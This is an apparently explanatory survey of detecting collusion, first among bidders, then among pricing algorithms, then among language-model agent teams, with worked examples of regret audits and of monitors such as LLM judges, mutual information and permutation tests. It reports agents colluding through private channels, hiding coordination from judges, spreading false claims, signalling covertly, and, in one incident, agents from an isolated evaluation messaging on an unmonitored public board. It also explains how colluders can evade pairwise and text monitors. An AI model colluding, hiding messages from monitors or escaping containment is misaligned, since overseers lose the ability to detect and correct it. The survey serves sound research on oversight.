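| Method | Complete cartels | Incomplete cartels |
|---|---|---|
| Two screens with fixed thresholds | Barely better than for incomplete ones | About 50% |
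| Random forest, screens for whole auctions | 81–83% | 61–77% |
| Random forest, with subgroup screens added | 81–83% | 67–84% |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance. The fixed thresholds recognised only 8–14% of the auctions with incomplete cartels. Adding subgroup screens helped, but accuracy still fell by about 16 percentage points as the share of outsiders' bids rose. Accuracy didn't fall when the researchers added simulated outsiders to bids from a third cartel, in Ticino. They suggest that real cartels bid more competitively when outsiders are present, an effect that simulated outsiders can't reproduce.

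These figures probably overstate how well the method would find a new cartel. Wallimann and colleagues trained the random forest on a random 75% of the auctions and tested it on the rest, so the training data included other auctions rigged by the same firms. The data also included only cartels that had been caught.

Rigged auctions are also rarer in most markets than in these data. *Detecting Cartels* (2005) notes that most economies probably have a low rate of collusion, which makes it less useful to look for industries with features that favour cartels. For the same reason, most of a screen's alarms may be false. An authority can reduce this problem by looking for firms that repeatedly appear in suspicious auctions.

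### When the cartel knows the screen

A screen can even help a cartel. Ortner and colleagues give an example in which the authority investigates all firms if the winning price jumps or collapses, because either change may mean a cartel has formed or broken up.

Suppose two firms have no costs and share contracts worth $100,000 each, so that each earns $50,000 per auction on average. A firm that undercuts the other gains an extra $50,000 once but ends the cartel. If the firms value each auction's profit at 40% of the previous one's, the lost future profit is worth only about $33,000, so the cartel can't survive. With the screen, undercutting starts a price war that triggers an investigation. A large enough fine then makes undercutting unprofitable, which can let the cartel survive.

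Ortner and colleagues recommend tests that don't penalise competitive firms. They call a firm competitive if it makes the most profitable bid it can in each auction, given what it knows and how the others bid. A test is asymptotically safe if the probability that such a firm passes approaches 1 as data accumulate, even when its rivals collude. A cartel can't use a safe test to threaten members who might leave, because a member who leaves and bids competitively can expect to pass.

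One safe test checks how often a firm loses by a tiny margin. Suppose preparing a bid costs 2% of the reserve price. A competitive firm should then lose by less than 0.1% of the reserve price in at most 5% of auctions (0.1 divided by 2). If it lost this narrowly more often, it could earn more by bidding slightly less. A cartel whose members all bid close to the reserve price would fail this test.

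The missing-bids test is also safe, and it limits how a cartel can respond to the first test. If the members keep their bids apart to avoid near-ties, they may leave the gap that Chassang and colleagues look for. The authority can also start with an easy but unsafe screen, and the combination is still safe if it investigates only the firms that fail a safe test as well.

If a cartel adapts to such tests, they should in theory almost never raise an alarm, because a firm would bid competitively if the expected fine exceeded everything it could earn from collusion. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and Kawai, 2025) retains this result in its appendix. But the tests can still reduce collusion, because passing them costs the cartel money. In one example, two identical firms earn the most when both bid the reserve price, but they have to lower some of their bids to pass the near-tie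 test. If the firms are only just patient enough to collude, this loss of profit makes their collusion collapse.

The number of cartels that a safe test catches is therefore a poor measure of its value. But the example doesn't show that safe tests stop every cartel. More patient firms might accept the lower profit, and a cartel that multiplies all its competitive bids by 1.1 would pass the missing-bids test because the proportional gaps between its bids stay the same.

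There is some evidence that real cartels adapt. In about 400 auctions in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009, bidders avoided near-ties and winning bids close to the reserve price, as a cartel trying to pass a variance screen might. But Ortner and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, and cartels can have another reason to avoid near-ties. The See-Gaster cartel kept its bids apart to make sure that the chosen firm won.

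Kawai and Nakabayashi provide more direct evidence by tracking firms before and after an intervention and comparing them with a control group. After the intervention, the firms' bids passed a test for bid rigging, but other evidence suggested that they were still colluding and actively concealing it. A cartel may therefore pass a screen because it has learned what the screen measures.

### How cartels come to light

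Many authorities rely on people who know about the cartel. Under a leniency programme, a member that confesses and provides evidence pays a smaller fine or none. This gives each member a reason to confess before the others do. Screens can strengthen that incentive, because a firm that expects to be caught has less to lose by confessing. Two of the eight See-Gaster firms applied for leniency.

People who don't attend the cartel's meetings may also become suspicious. A buyer may notice an unexplained price rise. *Detecting Cartels* describes how a sales representative can come to wonder why his firm has told him not to bid for certain customers.

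COMCO, the Swiss competition authority, lists compliance programmes, whistleblowers and public buyers among its sources, and it developed statistical screens to depend on them less. Its main bid-rigging decisions from 2007 to 2019 imposed about 34 million francs in fines. Wallimann and colleagues attribute only one of these cases, See-Gaster, to a screen. Authorities in Brazil, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States also use statistical analysis to look for bid rigging.

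Leniency and tip-offs work less well against collusion among AI agents. If pricing programs learn to collude without anyone intending it, there may be no employee who knows enough to confess.

### Why courts want evidence of an agreement

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between rivals, and parallel prices don't prove that an agreement exists. Two petrol stations may raise their prices on the same day because oil has become more expensive, or because one saw the other's new sign. A court can order firms to stop meeting, but it can hardly order them to ignore their rivals' published prices. Tacit collusion, which involves no agreement, is therefore often legal even when it costs customers as much as an explicit cartel.

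US courts look for "plus factors", additional evidence that parallel behaviour results from an agreement. A common one is that firms acted against their own interests, as *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) explains. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must allege more than conduct consistent with collusion, such as simultaneous price rises.

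Ortner and colleagues argue that failing a safe test is the kind of evidence such a complaint needs, because competition can't explain the failure. But a safe test doesn't distinguish an explicit cartel from a tacit one. Firms that hold back only because they expect retaliation also pass up profit in each auction, so they can fail the test without having made an agreement.

A firm's choice of pricing algorithm may be another kind of plus factor. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* considers firms that choose a less accurate algorithm because its predictions will match their competitors'. This choice could count as acting against their own interests. To prove it, an authority would have to compare the firm's algorithm with the alternatives, which is easier if the authority can audit the software than if it sees only the prices.

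## Can an audit tell a colluding pricing algorithm from a competitive one?

An audit can show whether a pricing algorithm competes if the seller keeps the right records and the auditor can estimate the seller's costs well. It can't show whether an algorithm that fails to compete is colluding or just setting bad prices. The computation is easy even with many sellers, because the auditor can examine each one separately. The harder problems are the amount of data an audit needs and disagreement about what counts as collusion.

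### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published simulations of markets in which every seller used Q-learning. This method keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price, usually charges the price with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. Each algorithm's only instruction was to maximise its own profit. After long training, the algorithms charged and earned more than competing sellers would. If one of two sellers cut its price, the other did too, and both then slowly returned to the high price.

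Other researchers doubted that this would happen in real markets, because the algorithms take so long to train and competitors could exploit them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) therefore repeated the experiment with language models, which need no extra training. In each market, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each copy saw past prices, its own sales and its own earlier notes, but couldn't message the other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation.

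Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two prompts, and both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. One prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The other just repeated that profit was the goal, and it led to higher prices than the first and total profits close to a monopolist's.

Some of the models' notes included the goal of avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced a model's notes with a warning about price wars. The model then charged substantially more. The sellers also tended to follow each other's price cuts and rises for several periods, as they would if they were punishing and rewarding each other.

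A later version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models and found prices above the competitive level in markets with two or three sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines whether such collusion persists when sellers use different models, prompts and information.

### Why high prices prove nothing

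Calvano and his colleagues write that collusion "is not simply a synonym of high prices". It also requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it unprofitable for a firm to undercut its rivals. An auditor who sees only a high price can't tell whether such a scheme exists.

As in procurement auctions, a high price may reflect a high cost that the auditor can't see. Demand can also push up prices. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more on weekdays because each hotel knows that more people want rooms then.

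Algorithms can also arrive at high prices by mistake. If two sellers use identical algorithms with no random element, both test the same prices at the same time, so neither discovers how much it could gain by undercutting the other. Even Q-learning with no memory of past prices can settle on high prices, although it can't punish a price cut it doesn't remember. Some researchers think such mistakes explain many apparent cases of collusion. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel concluded in 2022 that Calvano's simulations were insufficient evidence that Q-learning systematically learns collusive strategies.

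Reading the source code may not help, because an algorithm that learns to collude contains no instruction to do so. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes querying the algorithm directly instead. An auditor could also check the seller's records for signs that the seller passed up profit.

### Regret in a five-round example

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) presents an audit of a seller's records. A seller counts as non-collusive if its prices are close to the most profitable response to the market it faces, including its competitors' prices. The audit needs only that seller's records, whereas the safe tests for procurement auctions, which use a similar idea, need every firm's bids.

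The audit measures regret, the extra profit that a seller could have made with different prices if everyone else's prices had stayed the same. Suppose a seller can charge $6, $8 or $10 for a product that costs it $4. In a busy round, it sells 10 units at $6, 9 at $8 or 5 at $10. In a quiet round, it sells 6 units at $6 and none at the higher prices. The seller knows which rounds are busy and charges $10 in those and $6 in quiet ones.

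| Round | Price charged | Profit at $6 | Profit at $8 | Profit at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (busy) | $10 | $20 | $36 | $30 |
| 2 (busy) | $10 | $20 | $36 | $30 |
| 3 (quiet) | $6 | $12 | $0 | $0 |
| 4 (busy) | $10 | $20 | $36 | $30 |
| 5 (quiet) | $6 | $12 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $84 | $108 | $90 |

The seller earned $114, more than it would have earned by charging any single price throughout. It therefore has no best-in-hindsight regret, which is the extra profit it would have made by charging the best fixed price.

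Calibrated regret is a stricter measure, in which the auditor can replace each price the seller used with a different one, wherever that price occurs. Replacing every $10 with $8 would have earned $6 more in each of the three busy rounds. Replacing the $6 prices would have lost money. The calibrated regret is therefore $18 over five rounds, or $3.60 per round.

The seller charged different prices in busy and quiet rounds, so it could tell them apart. A competitive seller would have used that knowledge to charge $8 in busy rounds. This seller may not have done so in order to avoid retaliation by a competitor, or it may have made a mistake.

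The result depends on the seller's cost c. In a busy round, replacing $10 with $8 gains

9(8 − c) − 5(10 − c) = 22 − 4c,

which falls to zero at a cost of $5.50. An auditor who doesn't know the cost uses plausible regret, the lowest calibrated regret for any cost in a range the auditor considers possible. If that range is $3.50 to $4.50, the plausible regret is $2.40 per round. If it is $3 to $6, the plausible regret is zero and the seller looks perfectly competitive.

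### The audit step by step

A real auditor doesn't have a table like this, because nobody knows how much the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. Hartline and colleagues solve this problem by requiring the seller's algorithm to choose prices with some randomness. For each round, the seller records the probability of each price, the price it drew, and the quantity it sold. These records form the transcript.

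The auditor first estimates sales at every price. Suppose the algorithm charges $8 with a probability of 10% and sells 9 units when it does. In rounds when the price is $8, the auditor divides the 9 units by 0.1 and records an estimate of 90. In all other rounds, the auditor records zero for $8. These estimates average 0.1 × 90 = 9 units, which matches actual sales at $8.

The auditor then computes the calibrated regret for a given cost c:

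R(c) = Σₚ max_q (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(p) [(q − c)xₜ(q) − (p − c)xₜ(p)].

Here T is the number of rounds, πₜ(p) is the probability of charging p in round t, and xₜ(p) is the estimated quantity sold at that price. For each price p, the auditor finds the replacement q that would have increased profit the most, then adds up the gains.

With 19 possible prices, there are about 2 × 10²⁴ ways to replace every price with another or leave it unchanged. But the best replacement for one price doesn't depend on the replacements for the others, so 361 comparisons are enough. Finding the cost with the lowest regret is also quick, because R(c) is a convex curve made of straight segments.

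Finally, the auditor adds a margin of error to the estimated plausible regret. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the regret that the authority will tolerate. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r will almost certainly pass, as long as it tries every price often enough. A seller whose plausible regret is at least 2r will almost certainly fail. Between r and 2r, either result is possible.

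### How much data does the audit need?

Let k be the number of possible prices, p̄ the highest of them, π the lowest probability with which the algorithm charges any price, and α the permitted chance of error. Quantities are scaled so that the most a seller can sell in one round is 1. The guarantee then holds after

T = 8(kp̄/r)² (1/π + 1)² ln(2k²/α)

rounds. (The theorem has a 2 in place of the 8, but its proof requires four times as many rounds as the theorem states.)

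In the five-round example, the seller can sell at most 10 units per round, so its regret of $3.60 is 36 cents per potential sale. To be sure of catching it, the authority should set r at 18 cents. If the chance of error is 5% and each price has a probability of at least 5%, the formula gives about 580 million rounds, even if the auditor knows the cost exactly. If the lowest probability is 1%, it gives 13 billion.

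A seller that makes a thousand sales a second could collect 580 million rounds in a week. At one sale a second, collecting them would take 18 years, and the audit assumes the seller's cost stays the same throughout. Randomizing prices more would shorten the audit, but it would also reduce the seller's profit and increase its regret.

The formula gives a sufficient amount of data, and a better analysis might reduce it. But under the current rule, even a seller with an estimated regret of zero can't pass until the margin of error is small enough, which takes about 36 million rounds at a minimum probability of 5%. Hartline and his co-authors acknowledge that the audit is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

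### One seller at a time

The auditor doesn't need to know what the other sellers did or why, because their prices matter only through their effect on this seller's sales. Auditing a hundred sellers therefore takes a hundred audits, not a search through every possible coalition. All the audits can use the same rounds. To keep the chance of any false alarm among a thousand sellers at 5%, each audit would need slightly more than twice as many rounds as in the example above.

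A result from game theory lets the auditor skip the search for coalitions. If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-round pricing game. In such an equilibrium, no seller can gain by changing its own price, given what its current price reveals about the market. A group that keeps prices above every such equilibrium must therefore include at least one seller whose calibrated regret does not approach zero.

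The audit identifies sellers that don't compete, but not which sellers worked together. It may also miss some coordination. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that some coordination is visible only when an auditor compares sellers. Tests of one seller's price level therefore always miss it, and regret audits can miss it under certain conditions.

### Sellers that never charge some prices

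The 2024 audit requires the algorithm to have some chance of charging every price in every round. Many competitive sellers don't do this. For example, a shop may charge $2.99 but never $3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) made such sellers auditable by introducing pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret consistent with the seller's records.

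If the seller had no chance of charging a price in a round, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it might have charged. This is the most it could have sold, since a higher price doesn't increase sales. If the records contain no lower price, the auditor assumes the maximum possible sales. For example, suppose our seller sometimes charges $6 in busy rounds but never $8. The auditor then assumes the seller would have sold 10 units at $8, as it would at $6, instead of 9. The estimated gain from replacing $10 with $8 rises from $6 to $10.

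A seller can pass if its regret is low even under these assumptions. It can safely avoid prices below its own cost, because no amount of sales would make those profitable. But a seller that always charges the same price will usually fail, since the auditor has to assume it could have charged more without losing any customers. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient than this and still reliably fail sellers with high regret.

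They also show why the authority should use calibrated regret. In the five-round example, best-in-hindsight regret failed to reveal the problem because the seller had private information about demand, but it can fail even without private information. Many standard learning algorithms favour whichever price would have earned the most so far, and a competitor can manipulate such an algorithm into charging high prices in a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers then earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet neither has any lasting best-in-hindsight regret.

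### When the auditor doesn't know the costs

The 2025 paper also tests what happens when the auditor has poor information about costs. In a simulation, two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 used Q-learning without memory to choose from 19 prices between 0.05 and 0.95. In most of the 100 runs, they ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Hartline and colleagues had given almost the same prices, 0.60 and 0.66, as an example of collusion in this market.

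After a million rounds, the seller with a cost of 0.10 had an estimated regret of about 0.012. If its cost had been 0.30, its regret would have been only about 0.003. An authority with a threshold of 0.006 would therefore catch the seller if it knew the cost was 0.10, but not if it thought the cost might be 0.30.

This comparison leaves out the margin of error. The algorithms tried a random price in only 1% of rounds, so the margin at 95% confidence would be about 150, in a market where regret can't reach 1. No seller could pass the full audit with so little data. But collecting more data wouldn't solve the cost problem. Apart from the loss from trying random prices, the seller's regret at the higher cost approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

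Bajari and Ye faced the same difficulty with construction bids. The authority has to narrow the range of costs by investigating the industry. It could also require companies that supply pricing software to record the costs their customers enter, although sellers could still enter false costs.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection by showing that prices can approach the monopoly level when one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and neither seller threatens the other.

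In their simplest model, two sellers have no costs and a customer buys from whichever is cheaper, at any price up to $1. Competition should push the price almost to zero. One seller, the learner, uses an algorithm that guarantees vanishing regret. The other, the randomiser, draws its price from a fixed distribution and never reacts to the learner, so it can't punish a price cut.

Suppose the randomiser picks any price between zero and $1 with equal probability. The learner converges on its best price, 50 cents, at which it sells half the time and earns an average of 25 cents per round. The randomiser sells whenever it draws a price below 50 cents, and earns an average of 12.5 cents per round. Customers pay an average of 37.5 cents for something that should cost almost nothing under competition.

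The randomiser can do even better by charging more than p with probability 0.37/p, for each price p between 37 cents and $1, and exactly $1 in 37% of rounds. The learner's expected earnings are then 37 cents per round at any price in that range, because a higher price reduces its chance of a sale by the same proportion. A tiny adjustment to these probabilities makes a price just below $1 the most profitable for the learner. At that price, the learner sells only when the randomiser charges $1. The randomiser makes the other 63% of sales at an average of 58 cents, so it also earns 37 cents per round.

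Customers pay about 74 cents on average, or 2/e of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this figure numerically for markets with up to 200 possible prices. They proved only that the average price stays above some fixed share of the monopoly price, but their theorems cover any no-regret learner and any competitor that earns at least as much as it would by pricing uniformly at random.

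If the learner has no calibrated regret and the randomiser has chosen the best distribution, each algorithm is approximately the best response to the other, so neither seller has a reason to switch. This contradicts the usual view that high prices result either from threats or from a failure to maximise profit.

### A dispute about definitions

The best reply is that the audit would catch the randomiser. The learner charges nearly $1 in every round, so the randomiser could have earned almost $1 per round, instead of 37 cents, by slightly undercutting it each time. Its regret is therefore about 63 cents per round. Hartline and colleagues point out that prices can't stay above the competitive level if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree, and say their result shows why the condition must hold for both sellers. An authority that audited only the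 learner would find nothing wrong, even though the learner also profits from the high prices.

The randomiser's behaviour can be defended, however, because regret is calculated as if the learner's prices would have stayed the same. In fact, the learner would have followed any lasting price cut, so the randomiser maximised its long-run profit by leaving prices high. Hartline and colleagues accept that algorithms may take such reactions into account, but they regard any high prices that result as collusive.

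The two sides therefore agree about the prices and the regret in this example, which an auditor could compute quickly, but disagree about what to call the behaviour. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, considers a seller that commits to a high price so that its competitors will raise theirs. He concludes that the seller's behaviour is not competitive, but leaves open whether it is collusion. An auditor couldn't distinguish this seller from one that charges the same price out of ignorance, and both would fail the audit.

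An authority could require pricing algorithms to compete, without deciding whether failing to do so counts as collusion. Hartline and colleagues think this rule would be reasonable because any seller can use an algorithm with vanishing calibrated regret, regardless of what its competitors do. However, the rule would go further than current competition law, which generally requires an agreement, and would penalise sellers that are merely bad at setting prices.

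## What can monitors learn from agents' messages and actions?

A monitor can use messages and actions to detect that agents' behaviour is linked, or that some agents are doing better than the rest. Messages and actions are much less useful for telling collusion from ordinary cooperation, especially before the outcome is known. Most of the calculations take little computing power, so a lack of evidence limits these black-box monitors far more than computation does.

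Many of the monitors in this section watch teams of language-model agents. Unlike competing sellers, who aren't supposed to coordinate, these agents have to, so a monitor can't treat coordination itself as suspicious.

### Comparing actions with the team's goal

*Colosseum* audits teams whose goal is known exactly. In one of its tasks, each agent represents a software engineer, and the agents discuss their plans before each claims a job from a shared list. The team earns points for completing jobs, with more for urgent ones, and loses points for effort and duplicate claims. Other tasks involve scheduling hospital patients and meetings.

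The auditor can divide the team's score among the agents and compute each agent's regret, which here means the extra credit it could have earned with a different choice. The coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus its members' average regret. For example, if two colluders have regrets of 1 and 2 and four outsiders have regrets of 4, 5, 5 and 6, the advantage is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

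Collusion that this comparison reveals may not show up in the team's total score. In the hospital task, some coalitions included the agent that controlled shared supplies. When the researchers told these coalitions to benefit themselves, their members did well and the team performed about as well as an honest one. The total score fell clearly only when the researchers told them to damage the team even at their own expense.

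Finding the team's best possible score can take a lot of computation. Six agents with nine options each have 531,441 joint choices, which a computer can check one by one, but a hundred such agents have about 10⁹⁵. Computing the coalition's advantage doesn't require this search, because the auditor changes only one agent's choice at a time, which means checking 900 options for a hundred agents.

*Colosseum* assumes that the auditor knows which agents are in the coalition. An auditor who knew only the coalition's size could sort the agents by regret and pick those with the lowest. But some agents will have the lowest regret in an honest team too, so the auditor would need many runs to tell a coalition from honest agents who had low regret by chance.

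### Plans that agents don't carry out

In its main experiment, *Colosseum* gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and compared the results with the same problems without one. The agents received no instruction to collude. In a second version, the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. A language model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many of the 19 models tested showed each change:

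| Change from the version without a private channel | Private channel only | Pair told to favour itself |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage increased | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| The judge's score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The agents' actions don't support *Colosseum*'s conclusion that most models have a propensity to collude when they get a private channel. Advantage rose with the channel for 11 of 19 models. If the channel had no effect, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19.

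The messages did change. The judge's average score rose by 0.51 points, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. *Colosseum* uses the term "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude but often don't act on the plan. In one test, colluding agents based on the model Kimi K2 gained little even when they chose first. They didn't take the better jobs that were available.

Even without instructions, some agents may still benefit from a private channel. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini on 50 versions of the problem and found that its advantage increased by 2.18 on average (interval 0.07 to 4.30). But they picked this model because it had shown a large increase in the first experiment, so the result needs confirmation. Larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones.

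Agents can also gain an advantage without writing anything suspicious, which *Colosseum* calls hidden collusion. Across the 19 models, changes in the judge's score had a weak negative correlation with changes in advantage, so a monitor can't substitute one measure for the other.

Teams were also less susceptible to collusion through the private channel when every agent could message every other. In the meeting task, colluders falsely claimed that a particular agent was unavailable all week. In most communication structures, belief in the claim grew roughly in proportion to the number of colluders repeating it, while the team's score changed less. A monitor that tracked only the score could therefore underestimate how far the false claim had spread.

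### What a judge can mistake for collusion

A language-model judge that reads a transcript to estimate whether agents are colluding can mistake efficient teamwork for collusion. In one of *Colosseum*'s examples, an agent with no instruction to collude sends another agent a private message, claiming one job and suggesting a different one for its partner. This avoids duplicate work, as the operator wants, but two colluders dividing up the best jobs might write almost the same thing.

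A judge's scores may also depend on how much agents write. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short, direct messages, and its score didn't change when it got the private channel. Models whose scores rose, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote more and were more willing to coordinate. Part of the average 0.51-point increase may therefore reflect harmless conversation.

People find these transcripts difficult too. Three people rated 36 of them using three differently worded questions. When the question was simply whether collusion had occurred, the judge agreed with the other raters' consensus about as well as an individual person did. The people agreed with each other less when asked whether agents had planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others.

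Mohsin and Rahman tested judges on cases where the researchers knew which agents had been assigned to collude. Committees of language-model agents discussed two options in public and then voted. In 1,000 committees, some agents had secret instructions to push through the option that the evidence didn't support. Another 1,900 committees had no collusion, though some of their agents coordinated honestly in private or openly preferred the unsupported option.

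The table shows how well four monitors detected collusion before the vote. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen collusive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Monitor | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on words and word pairs | 20% | 0.68 |
| ModernBERT, a small language model trained for the task | 18% | 0.72 |
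| Judge based on Qwen3-14B | 10% | 0.67 |
| Judge based on Mistral Small 24B | 25% | 0.67 |

If 100 of 10,000 committees were collusive, the best of these monitors would catch 25 of them and raise 99 false alarms. Judges were also bad at identifying the colluders. The group the best judge named overlapped with the true coalition by only 29%.

After the vote, both judges' AUROC rose to 0.97. But a rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option reaches 0.99 without using the discussion. So a high score after the vote doesn't mean a judge can detect a plan in time to stop it.

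Mohsin and Rahman didn't test the largest commercial models as judges. Stronger judges might catch more, but in over half of the attempts no colluder publicly argued for the target option. When agents discuss their collusion openly, simple methods can detect it. On a separate set of such conversations, a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89.

Examples of a type of collusion also help monitors detect it. Rose and colleagues had agents play blackjack while a coalition used public messages to signal which cards had been dealt. Judges based on strong Claude models couldn't separate collusive from honest games unless they had seen examples of that type of signalling. With examples of a different kind of collusion, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 collusive games.

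### When one agent's actions predict another's

A monitor can look for links between agents without understanding their messages. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, use mutual information, which measures how much one player's action reveals about another's. For players X and Y, it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))],

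where p(x,y) is the probability that X does x and Y does y, and the sum runs over all pairs of actions. If the players act independently, p(x,y) equals p(x)p(y), every logarithm is zero, and so is the mutual information.

Suppose two players in rock paper scissors each choose every move a third of the time. If one always makes the same move as the other, their mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If they coordinate this way in half the rounds and play independently in the rest, it is 0.33 bits. Bonjour and colleagues found that mutual information can detect varying levels of collusion in repeated rock paper scissors, and extended the method to poker, where players can't see one another's cards.

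Estimates of mutual information from real data are rarely exactly zero, because some moves coincide by chance. In this example, the estimate for two independent players would be about 0.03 bits after 100 rounds. In an auction, even honest bidders' results are linked, since one bidder's win is another's loss. The monitor therefore has to compare its estimate with the value honest agents would produce.

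### Shuffling the winners

A permutation test makes this comparison by shuffling the data. In the advertising auction, suppose the monitor suspects that agent A uses the word "solid" to tell agent B that it is B's turn to win. A uses the word before four of ten auctions. B wins three of those four and one of the other six.

The monitor writes the name of each auction's winner on a card, shuffles the ten cards and deals one to each auction. Every agent keeps the same number of wins, but the shuffle breaks any link between the wins and A's messages. B's four cards can land in 210 different ways. In 24 of them, exactly three of B's wins follow the word, and in one of them all four do. Chance produces a link at least as strong as the observed one in 25 of 210 cases, or 12%, so the observed link isn't convincing evidence.

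Suppose the monitor has four times as much data in the same proportions. A uses the word before 16 of 40 auctions, and B wins 16, including 12 that follow the word. A random shuffle of B's wins would now produce a link this strong only about once in 3,000 tries. B's wins can be arranged in 63 billion ways, but the monitor can estimate the probability from several thousand random arrangements.

The monitor must also correct for the number of links it tests. Twenty agents form 380 ordered pairs of a sender and a winner, so testing each pair at the 1% level would produce about four false alarms, even if the monitor checked only one word. A better method is to record the strongest link between any word and any winner in each shuffle, and raise an alarm only if the strongest link in the real data is stronger than nearly all of those recorded from the shuffles.

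Shuffling is fair only if every order of winners would be equally likely when the agents are honest. Suppose A writes "solid" when it expects many visitors to the website, and B's company values busy days more than its competitors do. B will then tend to win after A uses the word, even if neither agent knows the other exists. If the monitor knows which days are busy, it can correct for this by shuffling busy and quiet days separately.

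Differences between agents' roles cause similar problems. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes a test of models' internal activity that assumes honest agents are interchangeable. When agents had different roles, the test's AUROC was 0.519, hardly better than chance. A black-box test that shuffles agents with different roles makes the same assumption.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

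A monitor that repeats its test every day becomes more likely to raise a false alarm the longer it runs. With a 1% false-alarm rate per day, an honest group has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm in 100 days. According to Mohsin and Rahman, Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) combines several tests of agents' text into a sequential test, which accumulates evidence across repeated runs.

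Rose and colleagues describe a general way to build such a test. Each day, the monitor calculates p, the probability that honest agents would produce a link at least as strong as the observed one. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score by 0.5/√p each day. For honest agents, this factor averages at most 1, so their score does not tend to grow. The probability that it reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor keeps checking.

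Three consecutive days with p = 0.01 each multiply the score by 5, so it reaches 125 and the monitor raises an alarm. A day with p = 0.5 multiplies the score by 0.71, so unremarkable days gradually cancel out earlier evidence. The guarantee requires each day's p to be valid given everything that happened before, which may not hold if honest agents have lasting habits that the test ignores.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes combining five kinds of evidence: mutual information, a permutation test, unusual wording, the timing of messages and actions, and the pattern of tool use. A classifier turns these into one score, and the monitor's threshold is set using runs known to be honest. The monitor needs at least 99 such runs to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%, and at least 999 for a rate of 0.1%. The guarantee also assumes that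 future honest runs resemble the earlier ones.

Ghanem argues that colluders would have to hide every kind of evidence at once to escape this monitor. Colluders would also try to adapt to it, and Ghanem proposes testing it against agents that keep changing their code. He notes that *Audit the Whisper* considers only adaptations within a fixed family of codes, and only agents without tools. The published performance figures for his own detector are placeholders, so we don't know how well it works.

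### Does computing time limit these monitors?

Computing time isn't the main limit on this kind of monitoring. According to Ghanem, computing the wording, timing and tool-use features takes time proportional to NT for N agents and messages of length T. A permutation test with K shuffles takes time proportional to KNT. With 1,000 agents, 1,000 words per agent and 10,000 shuffles, that is 10 billion steps, or about ten seconds at a billion steps per second.

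Testing every pair of agents takes longer. A thousand agents form 999,000 ordered pairs, so testing them all over 1,000 rounds with 10,000 shuffles takes about 10 trillion steps, which the same computer would finish in under three hours. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, far more slowly than the number of possible coalitions.

However, testing pairs can miss a coalition whose pattern appears only in a larger group. Suppose A and B each toss a coin to decide whether to bid high or low, and C bids high if their bids differ and low if they match. Any two of the three bids are independent, but together they determine the third. Ten agents could follow a similar rule that leaves no detectable pattern among any nine of them, so with a hundred agents the monitor would again face trillions of possible groups of ten.

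If the agents also broke the rule occasionally at random, no known algorithm would remain fast as the coalition grew. Cryptographers have based encryption schemes on the hardness of a closely related problem, learning parity with noise. But the rule leaves nine of the ten bids completely random, so it would do little to keep prices down. Colluders who want to affect prices usually have to coordinate in ways that leave simpler traces.

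Language-model judges cost more than statistical tests but are still affordable if they read each message once. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents from an isolated evaluation at OpenAI exchanged over 70,000 messages on a message board. If the average message had 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and a judge cost $3 per million tokens, reading them all would cost about $42, while comparing every pair of messages would cost about $3 million. However, nobody was monitoring the board, so a judge would not have received the messages.

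## What can monitors learn from inside the models?

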